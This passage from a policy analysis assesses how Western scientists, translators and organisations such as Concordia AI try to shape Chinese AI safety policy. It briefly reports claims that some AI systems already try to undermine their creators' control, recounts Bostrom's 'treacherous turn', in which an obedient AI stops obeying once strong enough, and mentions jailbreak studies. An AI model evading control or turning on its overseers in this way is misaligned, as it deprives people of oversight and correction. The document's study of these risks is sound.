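The Shanghai statement addressed part of that criticism. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and gave examples. As Concordia AI noted, earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The signatories called for mandatory safety testing and monitoring, research on systems designed to be safe from the start, and red lines, and said an international body could help verify that the red lines are observed.

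Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Wei directed its AI institute. The two probably brought IDAIS closer to the everyday work of Chinese rulemaking than any of its more famous participants did.

IDAIS reports that the scientists afterwards presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, again without naming them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records one high-level meeting that week. On 24 July, two days before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened, Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met Hinton and other experts. Concordia AI adds that Yao attended, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. During the conference Hinton also met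 Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

These contacts involved more senior officials than any others in the series, but it is unclear how much IDAIS had to do with them. Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the Shanghai statement, and the city government described its guests as experts attending WAIC. Hinton had won a Nobel Prize the year before and would probably have received such invitations anyway. The official accounts do not reveal which risks the two sides discussed.

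The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that a Safe AI Forum delegation had visited Yao's college at Tsinghua the month before, but it records no contact with Chinese officials. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, published the full statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted in the statement that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow.

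The London proposals are the most practical of the five. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact. They considered such delays especially important for open-weight models, and also recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of those models' training data, though they admitted this would only slow its spread. They asked countries with leading AI industries, particularly China and the United States, to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. Companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order would have to screen customers' requests.

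The demands became less sweeping over these two and a half years. The call for a third of research spending became "a significant fraction" in Venice, and the London text gave no figure. Calls for immediate shutdown gave way to calls for delayed release. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears in the London text only as a later danger, of which current cyber risks should serve as a warning.

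The London demands should be easier for a government to accept. A Chinese official who doubts that AI could escape human control still has reason to keep hacking tools away from terrorists, and China could run a testing centre as a national project without having to trust Washington. But if China adopts such measures, it will be harder to tell whether the scientists influenced the decision, because officials might have adopted them anyway.

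### Why a meeting might change policy

Supporters expect these dialogues to help in four ways. Participants can develop a shared threat model, meaning an agreed account of what could go wrong and what evidence would show it was happening. They get to know and trust each other, which makes it easier to work together later or to ask what a puzzling announcement means. A Chinese scientist who warns about loss of control can point to Yao and Hinton to seem less eccentric. People such as Xue can take what they hear back to the officials they advise.

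*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes another benefit of publishing a joint statement. Developers or governments on each side may skip a safety measure because they expect the other side to skip it too. If prominent experts from both countries sign the same warning, each side learns that people on the other side take the danger seriously, and knows that the other side has learned this too. Caution then seems less likely to give a rival the advantage.

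The study is more of a handbook than an evaluation. It draws on three earlier series or conferences, including the Pugwash meetings of Cold War scientists, as well as manuals for Track 2 talks and its three authors' own work in AI governance. They acknowledged that little research existed on AI safety dialogues and that they had limited experience of them. Heide, one of the three, was also the press contact for the first IDAIS meeting, and the study came out the day CHAI announced the Oxford statement.

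Much of the advice is about keeping discussions from becoming negotiations. Organisers should take money only from funders without a strong partisan or national stance, encourage participants to work on technical questions together, and leave time for meals and excursions. They should apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Smaller working groups can help when a discussion gets stuck. Good interpreters, or a glossary of key terms, can keep people from misunderstanding each other.

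The study also recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem, will respect the meeting's rules, and have good connections to the groups the organisers hope to influence. Participants from other countries make the event look less like a contest between China and the United States, but they can also favour the American side, because most countries with leading AI experts are American allies. IDAIS has followed this advice on participants, with signatories from Canada, Britain and Singapore as well as China and the United States, but not on location. The study suggested neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and IDAIS has never met in either country. The two meetings in China had a practical advantage, because the organisers reported talks with Chinese officials only after those two.

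Guest and colleagues also describe how a dialogue could do harm. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe also imply that it will be very powerful, so some listeners may conclude that their own side should build it first. The researchers said that they and people they knew had repeatedly seen this reaction. Participants may lose influence at home if critics accuse them of dealing with an adversary, or if officials think they are conducting foreign policy without permission. Technical knowledge that helps build stronger models may also leak. The researchers propose keeping military uses off the agenda, making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and setting rules against sharing technical details.

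*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), an article from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that scientists can help countries collaborate on AI safety. It notes that governments define AI safety according to their own politics, so talks between them are bound to be political, while scientists work from evidence and are more comfortable than politicians with uncertainty and criticism. The article points to the UN's climate panel and to the international report on AI safety that Bengio led, with contributors from 30 countries. It cites the Beijing dialogue as proof that such exchanges can continue despite rivalry between states.

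The Beijing dialogue proves only a modest claim. Chatham House warns that scientific meetings are subject to political influence, that politicians can use experts for their own purposes, and that the meetings' value depends on whether their findings inform policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an imperfect comparison for IDAIS, since governments set up the panel and receive its reports, while nobody in government has to read an IDAIS statement.

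Scientists can also agree on research without addressing policy. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics such as how to test AI systems and assess the risk of losing control of them. Lam Kwok-Yan, the institute's executive director, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. A list of research priorities is probably easier for scientists from rival countries to sign than a call for binding rules, but it is also less directly related to regulators' decisions.

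### How well the theory holds up

A joint statement shows only that the organisers chose the participants well if those participants agreed before they arrived. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines after the Beijing meeting, according to Silicon UK. This agreement is unsurprising, given that the advice to organisers is to invite people who already want to solve the problem.

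The Beijing meeting reached Zhang Peng and Li Hang, who had not previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Later that month, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI made what Concordia AI considered their strongest public statements yet in favour of safety measures. Zhang Hongjiang called for at least 10% or 15% of AI research spending to go to safety, apparently for the first time in public. The timing fits the idea that a joint statement gives Chinese advocates cover to speak, although the two men may have been moving that way already. Zhang Hongjiang had also endorsed more than twice as much, a third, in two IDAIS statements, so a signature may overstate what a person is willing to argue for alone.

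The signatories' lack of power is a more serious problem. Fu Ying has left government, Xue advises it, and Yao runs academic institutes, so none of them can issue a rule. Worries about AI can also reach China's top leaders without IDAIS. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at WAIC that AI could improve itself beyond human control. Zheng is not listed as a signatory for any of the first four IDAIS meetings.

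Guest and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, and advised organisers to make sure everyone understood how little influence some participants had. This lack of influence may be greater on the American side. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading American AI developer to sign the Venice or Shanghai statement. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether any American company or agency intends to follow the proposals.

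The statements also do not bind anyone who signs them. As Concordia AI noted, Zhipu and ByteDance did not commit themselves to any specific safety measure when their employees signed in Beijing. The IAPS study offers two replies. First, it predicts that much of a dialogue's influence will come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, with the public statement as a supplement. Second, a text with no legal force can become a rule if someone with authority adopts it. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California recommended precautions for genetic engineering, which the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then adopted. The first reply is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because those conversations are private. The second is stronger, but the American scientists at Asilomar were advising an agency in their own country that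 was ready to act.

Most of the evidence of success comes from people with a stake in the series. FAR.AI reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four conveners, said after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing their policies and regulations, but he did not name any policy. Concordia AI's reports are more detailed and more cautious, but its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

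Some outside organisations have also given the dialogues credit. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted that its own proposal for behavioural red lines resembled the one from Beijing. This suggests that the idea has spread, but not that it spread within the Chinese government. Carnegie Endowment (2024) treated the scientists' joint statements as part of a surprising convergence between Chinese and Western views of frontier risk. However, Carnegie is not fully independent, since its president had signed the Venice statement the month before, and a convergence could have other causes. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, several years before the first dialogue. But they think international forums helped make the subject respectable in China, citing the 2023 British summit and a statement on extinction risk from the Center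 for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, goes further, saying that Track 2 statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, informed later negotiations between governments. Confirming this claim, or Zhang Ya-Qin's, would require identifying the text that changed and finding someone who worked on it, as Sheehan did for the rules that protect delivery drivers.

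## Does translation carry safety ideas into China?

An essay or a book can reach many more people than a dialogue, which reaches a few dozen. People outside China sometimes pay for or help arrange Chinese translations of Western writing on AI safety, as they have with some books and a lecture course. Probably more often, a Chinese news site, blogger or scientist translates an English text without any prompting from abroad. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, says in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024) that when Sam Altman of OpenAI or Stuart Russell gives an interview, several Chinese outlets swiftly translate and analyse it. Funders can take credit only for translations they supported, and those add little if Chinese media would have covered the same text anyway.

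### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on coverage that no outsider arranged. It analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays, all of which predict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who trained for two years in written Chinese and Cantonese, did the analysis during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

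| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
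| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates total readership at over a million for "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. The best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. Large financial and technology sites covered all four essays, but state-affiliated bodies took less interest. The state outlet The Paper covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

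AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant". Amodei is a leading supporter of American controls on chip exports to China, and the essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Duff classed the framing of 85% of the 61 sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. Duff also describes the coverage as sympathetic, but a summary that takes no position is not an endorsement. On Zhihu, where people say what they think, some commenters dismissed "AI 2027" as close to science fiction, and many objected to its portrayal of China.

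Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Some writers softened the wording, and others cut passages. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and another account discussed the misuse of AI to seize power without saying that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind. AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" left out every event involving China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. It kept the general discussion of authoritarian misuse.

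Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices without instructions from the state, because the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some sources did mention the rivalry. Editors may also have judged that their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

The cuts weaken the argument of "AI 2027" more than Amodei's. The Wall Street News version keeps Amodei's warnings about AI systems that escape control. But in "AI 2027", developers cut corners on safety because of the race with China. Readers of AI Era's timeline learn that AI might take over, but not why people who saw the danger would keep developing it.

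### How far the readership figures go

View counts measure clicks, and nobody knows how many came from officials or from engineers at Chinese developers. Duff did not measure what readers believed before and after seeing the coverage, or compare them with similar people who had not seen it. People who open an article about superintelligence may already worry about it, or may enjoy the subject. Some came for other reasons, as when "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well.

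The choice of essays also limits the findings. These were among the most talked-about Western texts on AI, so their coverage in China is weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary safety paper. Duff does not explain how the search for sources worked or who checked the judgements about tone.

The study is good evidence that Western safety arguments are easy to find in Chinese, but it does not support Duff's stronger claim that Western authors have more impact on Chinese discussions than they may think. Duff relies on Sheehan's account of how Chinese journalists and scholars bring foreign debates into regulation to link readers to policy. That link is plausible, but none of the 61 sources connects any of the four essays to a rule or a company's decision. Duff's practical advice is better supported. Organisers of dialogues can probably assume that technically minded Chinese participants know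 the basic arguments, and they can check by asking them.

Duff also infers from the uneven coverage that China has no coherent, state-led account of where advanced AI is heading, which leaves room for Western ideas. That room may be shrinking. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC in July 2026 points to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before. The essay suggests that the Party is moving towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power, while Western debate focuses on existential risk from superintelligence. If the Party adopts an account of its own, editors may fit foreign arguments into it or leave them out.

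State media are more open to a foreign idea when a Chinese scientist presents it. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about an international open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Zeng argued that safety should come first.

### The 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues

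Footnotes are better evidence of influence than view counts because they show that a particular person used a particular text. In June 2021, seven computer scientists at Peking University published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It was one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The seven included Huang Tiejun, a leader of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Gao Wen, who ran another major laboratory. Much of the paper's framework came from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

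They borrowed Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI system that obeyed people while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop. They also repeated his four ways of giving an AI system safe motives: writing the rules or goals directly, limiting its ambitions, starting from a system whose motives are already acceptable, and specifying a process for it to work out the right values. Their reference list includes the English editions of *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, as well as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author was Amodei, so they seem not to have needed a translator. A consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the work, so they did not need foreign money either.

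Gao's article was important because Gao had access to policymakers. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) notes that Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and was then the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. Gao's article warned that without enough countermeasures, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would inevitably be catastrophic. But the study session was in 2018, before the article, so Gao cannot have presented its conclusions there. Sheehan adds that it was unclear for some time whether such concerns were reaching government deliberations. At WAIC in 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

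It is also uncertain how much Bostrom changed the scientists' minds. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, Huang wrote about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015. Huang was mostly hopeful then, but admitted it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. Bostrom's book could explain Huang's darker tone in 2021, but so could the other reading and research Huang did in the six years between the two texts.

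The same essay describes the 2021 article as meandering and in places confused. Liu and colleagues treat machine consciousness as both a goal and a danger, and they call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil human values shortly before saying the method would be extremely difficult. They borrowed the vocabulary of AI safety but did not develop a research programme from it. Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but the Beijing Academy of AI has not become a major producer of safety research.

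A harsher reading is that such articles are for show. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* argues that Chinese scientists have learned which phrases Western journals like, and that online safety forums in China consist mostly of expatriates who repeat or translate Western concepts. The criticism may be true of the forums, but it fits the 2021 article poorly, because the group published it in a Chinese journal of engineering strategy. According to the essay on the three scientists, most of their remarks on AI risk were also in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted in English.

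More recent scholarship depends less on a single foreign book. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares several scientific proposals for controlling superintelligence. One is Yoshua Bengio's plan for "scientist AI", systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang reports that many consider this plan too idealistic, and finds a more solid logical basis for superalignment, the attempt to keep systems smarter than people aligned with human aims.

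### Books and courses with outside help

Outsiders helped with some Chinese editions. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post from the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), says that a growing group of people with careers in this area helped support two of them. These were *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on keeping AI under human control, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. CITIC Press, a large Chinese publisher, brought out *Human Compatible*, and Huang and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI endorsed it. Concordia AI also ran a lecture series on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with speakers including Tegmark, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. It translated several English texts to publicise the series.

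Huang and Zhang were already interested in AI safety, so the Chinese edition of Russell's book probably changed little for them. It may have mattered more to students and engineers who trust their recommendation. A book with a Chinese publisher and Chinese endorsements is also easier to cite in an official setting than a foreign blog post.

The best-known argument against rushing translation came from within effective altruism. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) warned that a first mass translation can leave a bad impression that nobody can later undo. One possible Chinese rendering of "existential risk", for instance, looks almost the same as the name of a computer game. The paper considered the danger especially great in China because the government may censor the material. It recommended starting with personal contact with a few experts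 and asking what a Chinese author would have written, rather than converting English texts.

Todd was writing about a social movement, and the argument is weaker for AI safety, which Chinese media have since covered at length on their own initiative. Outlets such as AI Era have probably already made the first impression. The advice about authorship has held up better. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* describes a project of this kind, in which Zeng Yi and 16 other thinkers versed in Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Western thought wrote about AI for a book that CITIC published in March 2020. What they wrote may differ from what a Western funder would have said about risk, but it is their own work rather than a translation of someone else's.

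### Translation out of Chinese

Far less material travels from Chinese into English. Bit Wise observes that English speakers seldom engage with Chinese thinkers on AI governance, and Sixth Tone links foreigners' poor understanding of Chinese views to a belief that China has no interest in AI ethics and risks. Someone in Washington who believes this has little reason to support talks or shared rules.

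Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in the *ChinAI Newsletter*, which had reached its 358th issue by May 2026. The newsletter is free, but readers who can afford to pay support it and its contributing translators. An early issue, *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, was about Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao proposed that an AI system should contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to change its own programming.

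A later issue of ChinAI gives some of the best evidence that Chinese officials read foreign safety work. It translated part of a 2025 report on AI safety by four authors from CAICT, the ministries of industry and public security, and an industry alliance. They cited a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), an international list of weaknesses in language models, and Stanford University's AI Index. They listed failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of more capable models. People at this level evidently find English-language research without a foreign sponsor to translate it for them.

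Ding's work also gives reason not to be too optimistic. CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 tested models for signs of power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. China Media Project makes a similar point, calling the regulator's standards "worlds away" from what people at Anthropic mean by safety.

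Other projects concentrate on official texts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated documents such as CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security shows that the paper already cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds commentary by specialists. One of them, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, explains that experts close to the Chinese state commonly respond to a new technology by listing its gains and risks, so such a list is not necessarily a sign of alarm. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* follows current events, and in September 2026 it covered a third version of TC260's safety framework and the internet regulator's warnings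 about loss of control.

American advocates use this material. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes statements by Xi and other leaders and cites a DigiChina translation. A collection of promising signals leaves out discouraging ones, some of which are not translated for a long time. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper published a full-page article on how AGI might change war. According to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), the first partial English version appeared a year later and contained errors.

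### What a paid translation can still add

A paid translation into Chinese makes a difference only if it reaches people who would not otherwise have come across the argument, either in the original or in a free summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder spends $20,000 on a translation and 10,000 people read it, which is $2 per reader. If 9,000 of them already knew the argument from English sources or WeChat, the funder paid $20 for each new reader. Few of those new readers will ever draft a standard or train a model.

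Software has made translation easy. At a panel in Beijing in 2024, Zhang Hongjiang remarked that all kinds of translation software had died once ChatGPT came out. Bit Wise published a machine-assisted English translation of that panel, correcting only the obvious mistakes. But a translated text may still get few readers. Soon after "AI 2027" came out, someone posted a full Chinese version made with Google's Gemini. It had drawn 105 views when a Zhihu thread about the essay already had more than 150,000. Readers wanted a summary and an argument, and Chinese sites provided both for free.

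A funder also cannot easily restore what Chinese editors remove, because a translation published inside China faces the same pressures as the one in Wall Street News, and one published abroad will have fewer readers. An author who wants Chinese coverage might do better to write the original so that its argument about loss of control still makes sense if editors cut the passages on the Party.

Paying for translation is more useful when commentators have no reason to translate a document for free. News sites choose dramatic forecasts, and even "Superintelligence Strategy", which is about deterrence, attracted only six articles. A manual for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons would probably attract none, and a mistranslated definition or threshold could make the test useless. A careful Chinese version, checked by someone who runs such tests, would cost little and could be ready before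 a standards committee starts drafting. Translation out of Chinese looks like an even better use of money, because English-language media do not summarise Chinese documents within a day, but it could affect Chinese policy only indirectly, through the decisions of Western governments and companies.

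## What can safety organisations based in China do, and who funds them?

A good translation of a testing manual helps only if someone in China brings it to the people who draft standards. The best-known organisation in a position to do that is Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, had worked in both China and the West. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode from October 2025, Tse described starting out at Tsinghua, becoming an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, and advising OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Tse then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethical principles. According to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a conference in Singapore, Tse had earlier been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan.

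### What Concordia AI does

Concordia is a certified social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. It is the only one in China that concentrates on AI safety and governance, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, 2024). Concordia published its first report on the subject in October 2023 (*New report on the state of AI safety in China*), when it was still called Concordia Consulting, and it now has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

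The 2024 report does not give Concordia's income or staff size. Concordia evidently wants its researchers to be in China, since a 2025 job advert, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, required the successful applicant to spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office.

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies, and helps companies write and apply safety frameworks, including one it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse agreed with the interviewer that Concordia has much in common with FAR.AI, the American organisation that helped start the IDAIS meetings, but pointed to Concordia's work on national policy and standards. The Luma event page *AI Governance in Singapore* lists Tse as an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance and a governance adviser to WAIC.

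These positions give Concordia access that a foreign expert would struggle to get. They don't reveal which clauses, if any, exist because of Concordia.

Concordia AI also holds events at conferences run by the state or state-backed institutes. It co-hosted a day on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2023, and hosted a forum at WAIC in 2025. Speakers at its 2026 forum included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. According to Concordia, they discussed open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time that week. Foreign scientists who speak at such a forum reach Chinese experts as guests of a Beijing organisation, at an event the leadership has endorsed.

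Concordia's staff also contribute to international work. Concordia AI noted at the 2024 Seoul summit that Ng was in the writing group for the interim version of the international AI safety report led by Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists Ng as a contributor. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng manages Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the AI summits and Track 2 dialogues. Ng is also an affiliate of that initiative, which was the partner for the IDAIS meeting in London.

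These contacts also carry information out of China. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. If learning that Chinese developers are considering a precaution makes an American developer more willing to take it, Concordia has had an effect that would not appear in any Chinese document.

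### The yearly reports

Many foreigners know Concordia through its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. After the first edition came out, Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the 2026 edition, which came out on 14 July and covers the year to June.

Nathan Labenz, the American host of The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China that month at his own expense and drew on the new edition in *Nathan Goes to China*. It reviewed what ten major Chinese companies disclose about safety. Of the ten, five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release.

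Concordia also counts Chinese research papers on frontier AI safety. It found an average of six a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives later figures of around 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. Labenz loosely estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, which suggests the Chinese field is no longer tiny by comparison.

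Zhou, Ng and Tse counted only safety papers on frontier models, mostly large general-purpose ones. Some of the rise may therefore come from safety researchers who switched from smaller systems to these models. To find the main research groups, they looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work, and required at least one of them to have three relevant papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024. Tse spoke of about 31 groups in 2025, in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou.

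The reports include findings that embarrass Chinese developers. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures, and that neither Zhipu nor the Shanghai AI Laboratory had disclosed tests for frontier risks. The Shanghai laboratory later became Concordia's partner. Concordia's monitoring platform rates open-weight models, most of them Chinese, as less safe for their level of ability than closed models, most of them American. FAR.AI's separate tests of how easily users can get round safeguards also found Chinese models weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

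### State institutes and university groups

Unlike Concordia AI, most Chinese organisations that work on AI safety belong to the state or to a university. Concordia reported that the Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety and governance laboratories in July and September 2024. The Beijing laboratory is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose dean is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

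A city institute has official standing from its first day, whereas Concordia had to earn its invitations. But that standing doesn't guarantee activity. At the end of 2024, Concordia had seen no news of work by the Shanghai laboratory since its launch. A city institute also answers to the government that created it, and Chinese city governments want their local AI companies to grow. The Beijing Academy of AI has a related difficulty, because safety rules would restrict some of its own work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as a government-backed institute that develops cutting-edge AI.

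Universities do most of the research. At Tsinghua, Xue Lan's institute for international AI governance runs a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts, and IAPS notes that the institute's leaders have spoken repeatedly about extreme risks. Technical groups at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong study alignment and try to break models' safeguards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua and Peking University among the founding members of CnAISDA, so they also help represent China abroad.

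In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub. Labenz, who attended the launch, reported that one of the hub's five founding board members was a European professor moving to Tsinghua. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces for safety researchers, as models for what they wanted to build. The researchers who presented credited earlier work by Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event.

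University researchers have secure posts and access to students, and they can publish in the same journals and conferences as their Western colleagues. They also have careers to protect, and Labenz described them as conventional academics who avoid seeming strange and seldom discuss unlikely disasters. He asked a professor who had published many safety papers whether colleagues shared estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity, as people in San Francisco do. The professor was surprised that anyone did.

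### The price of a Beijing address

Concordia's staff can discuss a draft in Chinese with the people writing it, and they know which phrases will sound foreign or hostile. Because Concordia is based in Beijing, an official who consults it has less to explain to a superior than one who consults an American foundation. This is probably why government bodies can ask Concordia for advice at all.

In return, Concordia has to stay acceptable to the state. Labenz heard of no formal list of forbidden topics, but according to The Cognitive Revolution, non-profits in China need official approval, mostly provide uncontroversial services, and cannot engage in political activism. China Media Project argues that the Party's plan to make AI a source of national strength seriously constrains Chinese companies and scientists. The professor Labenz met said colleagues did not really read "AI 2027" because it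 was too political, although Chinese media covered the essay widely.

These limits still leave some room for criticism. In September 2026 Concordia AI published an article on whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly, a practice that many Chinese companies depend on. Concordia's remark about the silent Shanghai laboratory mildly criticised a government project, but the organisation is much blunter about companies than about the government. The 2024 report treats the control of political content as separate from frontier safety, does not discuss whether such control is legitimate, and leaves out autonomous weapons.

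Both omissions may be innocent, since the report is about catastrophic risks outside the military. But a reader cannot tell whether Concordia leaves a subject out because it is irrelevant or because it is dangerous to discuss. Its choice of emphasis is also hard to interpret. In 2025 Tse wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Beijing would welcome that message, and it also suits an organisation whose purpose is cooperation. Neither fact makes the message false, but both are reasons to check Concordia's judgements about the government more carefully than its counts of papers.

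### Where the money comes from

Concordia has disclosed a little about its income. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote in 2024 that no government or political group funded it, and that it had received consulting fees, unrelated to the report, from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They did not name the companies or give the amounts. Their statement also does not mention foundation grants, so it doesn't show whether Concordia has received Western philanthropic money.

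The fees create a possible conflict of interest, because Concordia assesses Chinese developers and some of them may be its clients. Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledged this. The fees also make it harder to credit Western donors with what Concordia achieves. If companies in the region would have paid for the same work anyway, a donor's contribution made little difference.

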